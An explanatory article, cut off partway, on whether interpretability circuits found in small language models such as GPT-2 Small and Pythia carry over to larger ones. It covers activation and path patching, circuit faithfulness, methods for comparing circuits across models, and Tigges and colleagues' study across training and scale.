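# Whether circuits found in small language models hold in much larger ones, and what path patching costs at scale

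## Circuits, patching and the standard example

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take apart a trained neural network's internal computation to explain how it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a language model's training procedure and data, but nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows. Those rules are in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The result is usually a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and of the connections between them that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers have found most of their circuits in small models, and it is not obvious that what they found also holds in the far larger models that people use and worry about.

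### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

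For each token of the input, the model carries along a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token and its position. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a running total:

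h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

Here h(0) is the starting code, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The logits are computed from the final state of the stream, so they are very nearly a sum as well. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one part of the model contributed to the logit for "Mary", and much of circuit research consists of measuring this.

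The components are attention heads and MLP (or feed-forward) layers. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. At each position, the head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. The closeness of each match determines how strongly the head "attends" to that position. The head then adds up the values, a third set of numbers, from the positions it attends to and writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head by changing either its attention (through the queries or keys) or the information it carries (through the values). An MLP layer works on each position separately.

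### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small. OpenAI released this model in 2019. It has about 124 million weights and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names.

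They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, because the sentence can continue in ways that involve neither person. This is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that merely makes some name likely raises both logits, and the increases cancel in the subtraction.

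A person could solve the task by finding the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the other. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small do roughly this. They sorted the heads into seven classes, listed in approximate order of depth (layers count from zero).

| Class | Heads | Layers | Position where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | 0 and 3 | second "John" |
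| Previous token heads | 2 | 2 and 4 | the word after the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5 and 6 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7 and 8 | final word |
| Name mover heads | 3 | 9 and 10 | final word |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10 and 11 | final word |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9 to 11 | final word |

The counts include three heads that Wang and colleagues labelled "fuzzy" because their attention is blurry. One is a duplicate token head and two are induction heads.

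Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and record that the name has already occurred. Previous token heads and induction heads reach the same result in two steps. A previous token head marks the word after the first "John" as having followed "John", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that marked word. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry the information that "John" is repeated to the last word of the prompt, where it enters the queries of the name mover heads and turns their attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

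The last two classes fit the explanation less neatly. Negative name mover heads lower the correct name's logit, which Wang and colleagues speculate may hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads contribute little until the regular name movers are disabled, and then they make up for most of the lost contribution. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

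Some of these head types also appear outside this task. An induction head generally attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and makes it more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in models with just two layers and showed that they work even on repeated strings of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that the formation of induction heads drives an abrupt change during training, and that these heads implement in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. In the IOI circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Name mover heads copy a name from the context to the output. Successor heads, which are not part of the IOI circuit but appear in work on ordered sequences, promote the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "4"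 after "3".

### Activation patching

A list of heads with job titles is a claim about causes, and looking at attention patterns cannot establish it. The basic causal test is activation patching. An activation is the output that a component computes on a particular prompt, and the test replaces one activation with its value from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs of the model:

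1. Run the clean prompt ("…John gave a drink to") and store the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail that decides the answer ("…Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John").
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the component carries information that matters to the choice. To put a number on the swing, Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the whole distance between the corrupted and clean runs:

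effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A result of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely.

Patching also works in the other direction, with corrupted activations going into a clean run. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of just the four S-inhibition heads from prompts in which John and Mary had swapped roles and patched them into clean runs. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before, even though the rest of the model was processing a sentence whose answer was "Mary".

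They also used patching to find out what those four heads transmit. It could be the identity of the repeated name (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the name that stood there). They built prompts in which the two clues conflict, so that they could vary each separately. The table gives the logit difference after patching.

| | Position clue intact | Position clue inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name clue intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
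| Name clue random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name clue inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Of the two clues, only the position clue flips the answer when inverted alone. Wang and colleagues fitted the six numbers with the sum 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Position is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted; name takes the same values, or 0 when random. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. So GPT-2 Small relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is.

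*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions of patching test different things. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour requires two components together, noising them one at a time identifies both, but denoising them one at a time identifies neither. If either component is enough, denoising identifies both and noising identifies neither. Name movers and their backups are close to this second case, so noising a name mover understates its importance.

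The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" still leaves one of the two names repeated. A component that only registers the repetition would do the same thing in both runs, so patching would miss it. For much of their work, Wang and colleagues used a more destructive corruption with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which has no right answer.

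### Path patching and direct effects

Patching single heads does not recover the whole IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda tried this, counting a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference as the metric and name-swapping as the corruption, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes extensive manual inspection and a more targeted method, path patching.

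Activation patching measures a component's total effect. Changing the output of an S-inhibition head makes every later layer recompute, so the name movers attend elsewhere and the logits change. This shows that the S-inhibition head matters, but not whether it acts on the logits directly or through other heads. A circuit is supposed to include the connections between components, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe two wirings that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result.

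Path patching isolates the direct effect. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver and lets the change in the sender's output reach that receiver alone. In Wang and colleagues' version, every other attention head between the two stays at its clean value, so the change can travel only along the residual stream and through the MLP layers. (The procedure takes several runs of the model for each test, and its cost is a subject for later.) They began at the output and worked backwards:

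- With the logits as receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Three raised the logit difference (the name movers) and two lowered it (the negative name movers).
- With the name movers' queries as receiver, four earlier heads stood out. These were the S-inhibition heads.
- With the S-inhibition heads' values as receiver, the duplicate token heads and induction heads appeared.
- With the induction heads' keys as receiver, the previous token heads did.

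Each round depends on the one before it, and each needed someone to examine attention patterns and decide what the new heads were doing.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths through a model. A researcher states which paths matter, feeds a different input into all the others and measures how much the output changes. They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, a very favourable case. Even in a model that small, the textbook account, in which a previous token head supplies the key and the query and value come straight from the tokens, explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing further paths through the first layer's heads raised this to 48.6%.

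### Faithfulness, and what it leaves open

The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. Averaging keeps what those prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about who is who. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from its normal 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, they left all the MLP layers running. Disabling every MLP after the first one destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads cannot perform the task on their own.

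A crude circuit can also get a high faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues built one with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the main circuit they proposed. This is probably partly because leaving out heads that hurt performance raises the score, even if some helpful heads are missing too. Heimersheim and Nanda give this explanation for such cases and call the problem unsolved.

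For this reason Wang and colleagues added a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. But when they searched for damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The 26-head circuit, the best known in the field, therefore leaves out some of what the model does on this task.

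The circuit did yield a prediction about behaviour. If GPT-2 Small works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

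### Why the work stays with small, open models

All of these tests require the model's weights and the freedom to run them as one likes, because patching means stopping the computation partway and changing the numbers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that the commercial interfaces to leading models expose neither the intermediate activations nor the gradients (the measures of how sensitive the output is to each internal number). Outside researchers are therefore limited to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

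Small open-weight models are easy to experiment on. A single graphics processor can hold many copies of GPT-2 Small, and testing every head on hundreds of prompts mainly takes time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at around 70 billion parameters. Beyond that size, they argued, the engineering becomes much harder and the hardware much more expensive. A model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, so its weights have to be spread over several machines, and the experiment's code has to work with that arrangement. Their solution was a shared service that hosts large models and runs other people's experiments on them, which removes much of the engineering but not the computation.

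Researchers also used small models out of strategy and habit. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one and two layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96, because they expected the simple patterns they found to help with larger models later. Many researchers have continued to use small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. More capable open models were already available. The count dates from 2024, and the share may have fallen since.

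Wang and colleagues defended their choice by analogy with biology, where studying one species closely often teaches something about others. Their initial look at GPT-2 Medium, a model from the same family about three times the size, was less reassuring. They again found a small number of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. They suspected that something more complicated was going on but did not pursue it.

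That was a preliminary check on the next model up. Does the finding hold in models hundreds or thousands of times larger, and is it practical to run the tests needed to find out?

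## What it means for two models to have the same circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit is a list of particular heads in GPT-2 Small, so it cannot hold unchanged in another model. Pythia-1.4b, from a family of open-weight models that researchers often use to compare sizes, has 24 layers of 16 heads, twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small. Head numbers don't correspond even between two models with the same layout. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so shuffling them along with their weights would not change what the model computes. Which head in a layer ends up doing which job depends partly on the random initial weights.

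A claim that the IOI circuit "holds" in a larger model must therefore mean something other than matching head numbers. It could mean that the larger model has heads of the same types, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads, or that the heads sit at the same relative depth, say three-quarters of the way up. It could also mean that the connections match, so that S-inhibition heads still act on the queries of name movers, or that the heads form at the same point in training. Or it could mean that the larger model follows the same algorithm, excluding the repeated name, but with quite different parts.

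Any of these can be true without the rest. If only the algorithm carries over, the small model's circuit helps predict which prompts the larger model will get wrong, but it doesn't help find the heads responsible. If relative depth carries over, it narrows the search for those heads, although each candidate still needs testing.

### Five axes of comparison

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, sorts such claims into five kinds, borrowing from the ways neuroscientists match up cell types between brains. He calls them axes of correspondence:

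- Functional: both models have components that do the same job.
- Positional: those components are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they form after a similar amount of training.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights, or have a similar geometry.

Trott treats function as the minimum, and probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes add confidence and detail. He thinks induction heads do well on four of the five axes, all but the configurational. Models of many sizes have them, they form at similar stages of training, they depend on previous token heads by definition, and they tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott does not list using the same algorithm as a separate axis.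 Matching the jobs of individual heads comes close, but two models could have the same head types and still combine them differently.

To try the scheme out, Trott chose about the simplest head there is, one that attends from each token to the token just before it. The Pythia models suit the purpose because their developers trained them on the same data and published copies saved during training. They also trained several sizes repeatedly from different random seeds, which change the starting weights. Trott took nine seeds of each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and 16 saved copies of each, and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. His score for a head was simply the average share of attention that it paid to the previous token:

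R = the sum of A(i, i−1) over tokens i = 2 to n, divided by n − 1

Here A(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

Trott concluded that these heads appear at a consistent time in training but not in a consistent position. In all four model sizes, the top head's score began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to every model and seed accounted for 95% of the variance. In larger models the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across sizes, the heads showed only a weak tendency to form in the middle layers.

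The evidence for matching development is weaker than the high correlations make it look. Trott correlated the training curves of every pair of models and got an average of 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise in the same stretch of training and then level off will correlate strongly, whatever the heads are doing. He also measured only attention, which he acknowledges does not establish what a head contributes to the output. The positional result is more informative. If retraining the same small model on the same data can move a head to another layer, a difference of a layer or so between a small model and a large one is no sign of a different circuit.

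### A formal test for the same algorithm

Comparing algorithms is harder, since it seems to require working out both of them first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid that requirement. One of their aims is to show that a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, so that researchers need to analyze only the small one.

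They call a high-level description of what a circuit does an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation of it. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The formal version uses the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen tolerance ε.

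In their test task, the network receives n numbers between 1 and n and must decide whether each number appears exactly once. Here are two of the six programs they wrote for it, worked through with n = 3.

| Input | Sort from high to low, then add 0, 1 and 2 | Replace each number with the count of smaller ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 becomes 3, 3, 3 (all equal) | 2, 0, 1 (no repeats) | yes |
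| 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 3 (not all equal) | 0, 1, 1 (a repeat) | no |

Both programs give the right answer for every possible list, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps. Only a network that follows the first program has to represent the sorted list somewhere.

Suppose the internal values of each network could be summed up as a point on a line. As an invented example, say the sorting networks lie at 1, 2 and 3 and the counting networks at 2, 3 and 7. The counting network at 7 is 4 away from the nearest sorting network, so the distance between the two interpretations is 4. With a tolerance of 1, they are not equivalent, even though the networks at 2 and 3 fit both descriptions.

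Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a procedure they call Congruity. They make variants of each model by corrupting components that have no bearing on the task, which should leave the algorithm alone. They then take two variants of model A and one of model B, and check whether the first variant's internal activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the outsider. (Closeness here means how well a linear formula can predict one set of activations from the other.) They do the same starting from model B. If the two models share an algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. If they do not, it should nearly always be closer. With s as the number of times the sibling wins in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

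congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In ten rounds, 10 sibling wins out of 20 give a score of 1, 15 give 0.5 and 20 give 0.

The procedure worked well on the number task, where they knew the right answer. They built 100 networks for each of the six programs, varying the number of layers and heads. Pairs of networks that ran the same program scored high. Pairs that ran different programs averaged 0.43 when both programs began by sorting, and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

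Sun and Toneva then turned to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier circuit analyses had concluded that each family uses one circuit across sizes, but that the two families use different circuits. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia is enough to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

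That would be a very useful result, but it is not yet well established. Models within a family also share their training data and tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens), which could make their activations similar even without a shared algorithm. The IOI test has no pair of models that separates the two explanations. Sun and Toneva also cannot explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium. The method still needs some causal testing of the large model to find out which components are safe to corrupt.

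The definition also doesn't specify how detailed a description of the algorithm should be. Every model that solves IOI has the same algorithm if "algorithm" means only that names go in and the right name comes out, but no two models do if it covers every detail of the computation. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence depends on the level of description, which in practice is set by the kinds of corruption used to make the variants. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a large model has "the same algorithm" as a small one.

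### What two code models share

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) found that two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, are similar in some ways but not others. The study tested 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as the "for" loop. Its circuits are sets of neurons in the MLP layers, so they are finer-grained than sets of heads and do not include connections.

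For each element, Wilam wrote varied prompts that all contained it and kept the neurons that were active on every prompt. He did the same with prompts in which the keyword appeared without its grammatical role, such as the word "for" inside a comment. He then removed the second set of neurons from the first, leaving those that respond to the construct and not just to the word. His main measure is the share of the first set that remains.

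The two models largely agreed on which elements have a high share. The rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, however, the share peaked at different depths, at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. The circuits for six simple Python keywords also built up differently. Qwen's had an early burst at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were almost empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly. Wilam advises that a result tied to a particular layer has to be located again in every model.

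A rank correlation of 0.65 is moderate, accounting for about two-fifths of the variance in the rankings. Part of the agreement may come from the programming languages, because Wilam found that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for both models. Some of the disagreement about depth could come from the method, which uses the same fixed threshold to count a neuron as active in both models, even though their activations may differ in scale.

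The study shows that two models can match in content but differ in location. Because it compares only two models of almost the same size, it provides no evidence on what happens as models grow.

### Two samples of prompts, two circuits

All these comparisons need a baseline for how much a circuit varies when the model stays the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this in five Pythia models. In their copying task, a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands plus a mixed control, with three separate samples for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

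They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that corrupts a model's connections one at a time and discards those whose corruption barely changes the output. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits.

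| Model | Connections in the whole model | Overlap, two samples from the same band | Overlap, samples from different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits from two samples of equally common words differ almost as much as the circuits for rare and common words. Only 21% to 27% of connections turned up in all three samples from the same frequency band. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words with largely different mechanisms.

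The circuits nevertheless performed the same function. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the circuit from one sample on another sample's prompts, its average accuracy stayed within 2% of its accuracy on its own prompts. Connections that appeared in only one condition were also useful in the others. Adding them to the connections common to all conditions improved accuracy there by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition. A smaller repeat of the experiment on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") gave similar results.

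They attribute this to redundancy. A model often has several routes that could each carry the same information, and a method that prunes connections one by one has to keep some and drop others. Tiny differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Disabling components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. Overlap was 0.79 between samples for the same rule and 0.21 between the rules. This time, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

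Overlap in the table falls from 0.80 to 0.39 as the models grow, even though each model is compared only with itself. The number of available routes seems to matter more than the parameter count, since Pythia-1b has fewer heads and connections than Pythia-410m and slightly higher overlap. This drop complicates comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher found a way to match connections between two models about the size of Pythia-1.4b and got an overlap of 0.4. That would not be evidence that their circuits differ, because Pythia-1.4b's overlap with itself is no higher.

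Comparing heads instead of connections makes circuits look more alike, but it also makes the test easier to pass. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five conditions and corrupted everything else, accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy was between 51% and 99%. A list of heads can appear to explain a behaviour when much of the accuracy depends on connections that nobody identified.

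### Different tasks, the same components

High overlap has the opposite problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components, ranked by a gradient-based estimate of patching effects. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of its prompts.

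By this definition the circuits were stable. In the median case, 89% of the components picked out for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while two random sets of a tenth of the components would overlap by only about 0.05. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. A second estimation method gave a gap of 5.4 points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

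MLP layers account for much of this overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that are not performing a specific function. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up over 90% of the average circuit. These models have only 26 MLP layers among 234 components, so circuits of about 23 components drawn almost entirely from those layers will be similar for any task.

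The overlap of 0.56 is thus partly a result of counting whole MLP layers as single components, and it may overstate the problem for circuits made up of heads, such as the IOI circuit. Heads do recur across tasks, though. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues read this as a sign of a shared algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that the same overlap would appear if both tasks merely needed the same general-purpose parts.

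Using smaller units does not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's. But in the median case, only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. So two models would have very little that is stable to compare at this level.

Even complete overlap within a single task does not show that the accepted description of the algorithm is right. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on IOI prompts that repeat both names, for instance by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts only on the full model. An algorithm that crosses out repeated names should find no answer in these prompts,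 and the wrong answer when "Mary" appears a third time. The model still favours "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly. The table gives the logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original IOI circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John". Researchers test the circuit by corrupting every other path, including those that would carry information about the repeated "Mary", so the isolated circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

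When they searched for circuits again using the new prompts, they found exactly the same heads, and the connections overlapped by 92% and 85%. The added connections came from the extra words in the prompts. The simple account, that the circuit crosses out the repeated name, still failed. So finding all seven of Wang and colleagues' head types in a much larger model would not show that it crosses out repeated names.

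Within one model, researchers can get past these difficulties by testing the circuit found on one set of prompts on another set. They cannot do this across models of different sizes, because a head from one does not fit into the other. Instead, they need to find the circuit in each model using several samples of prompts, to measure how much it varies within that model. They also need to find the circuit for an unrelated task, to see which components appear whatever the task. Finally, they need to intervene on the larger model's heads, to check that those with familiar attention patterns have the same effects as the similar heads in the smaller model.

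## Four tasks followed through the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct published test of whether circuits stay the same as models grow, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They started from a question about training, because researchers usually look for a circuit once, in a finished model, while companies often keep training models they have deployed. They looked for the same circuits in copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training, and because Pythia comes in many sizes, they could also compare small models with larger ones. They concluded that studying a small model can tell researchers something about a larger one. Their best evidence comes from IOI, the only one of their four tasks for which they checked the algorithm step by step.

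### The design

Pythia's developers saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the series spans 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues ran models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks that others had already studied in other models.

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation | Corrupted prompt | Examples |
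|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | the second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | a woman's name replaces the man's | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | the first year becomes 1701 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

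They scored the first two tasks by logit difference. The other two have several right answers, so they used probability difference. For the greater-than prompt above, they added up the model's probabilities for 33 to 99 and subtracted those for 00 to 32.

To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a gradient-based method that estimates the importance of every connection at once. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others. They did this at every checkpoint for the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Because of the compute required, they didn't search for circuits in the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and studied only their behaviour.

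### Abilities and head types appear together

Every model except Pythia-70m finished training with about the same performance on each task. The models also learned the tasks at similar points in training, and beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. The models above 70 million parameters all learned the pronoun task at about the same rate, and those above 160 million all learned greater-than at about the same rate. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The two largest were slower, with learning curves more like Pythia-160m's.

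Tigges and colleagues suspected that a model can learn a task only as fast as the attention heads it needs can form. They scored the heads in each circuit for four behaviours: induction, succession, moving names, and copy suppression. A copy suppression head attends to earlier words that the model is already predicting and lowers their logits. To score a head for moving names, they calculated what it would write if it attended only to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens it promoted most. To score it for succession, they counted how often it promoted an item's correct successor above every other candidate on their list of numbers, days and months. They then added up the scores of all the heads in the circuit.

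In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Successor heads appeared at around the same time, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterwards. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads appeared over a similar period, but how quickly they developed and how strong they became varied between models.

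The order of events supports the idea that these heads produce the abilities, but it is weak evidence by itself, because much else changes in a model over the same few billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the common timing may fit the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, which required each skill equally often for every model. If that explains the common timing, a model of any size trained on a different mixture of text could develop the abilities at different times.

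### Heads change jobs while performance holds

The heads that perform a given function often change during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at around 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks did not drop. Tigges and colleagues thought this stability might be partly due to self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a lost one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small, but they did not test this.

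The total successor score of a circuit also fell later in training, but performance on the greater-than task did not. The strength of a head type in a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the model does the task. The researchers suggest that fewer heads might be doing the job, each with more influence on the output.

Tigges and colleagues also compared the components of each checkpoint's circuit with those of earlier checkpoints. Circuits in larger models changed less, and less suddenly, than those in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, though the pronoun circuits could change considerably even late in training. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that larger models' circuits overlap less when the sample of prompts changes, but they compared connections in finished models rather than components over time. Both findings could hold, since a larger model could well keep using the same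 components while having more connections for the search method to choose between.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse head positions, because a list of heads from a small model can go out of date as that model continues training, even before anyone tries to apply it to a larger one.

### Checking the three steps of the IOI circuit

If the heads change, the algorithm might change too. To find out, Tigges and colleagues first identified Pythia-160m's IOI circuit at the end of training, using the path-patching procedure that Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 Small. They found a three-step circuit much like the one in GPT-2 Small. Heads that detect repetition feed into the S-inhibition heads, which feed into the name movers. The name movers then act on the logits alongside the copy suppression heads.

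They then measured how much of the influence at each step came from the expected kinds of head:

score = total effect of the expected heads / total effect of all the heads that could act at that step

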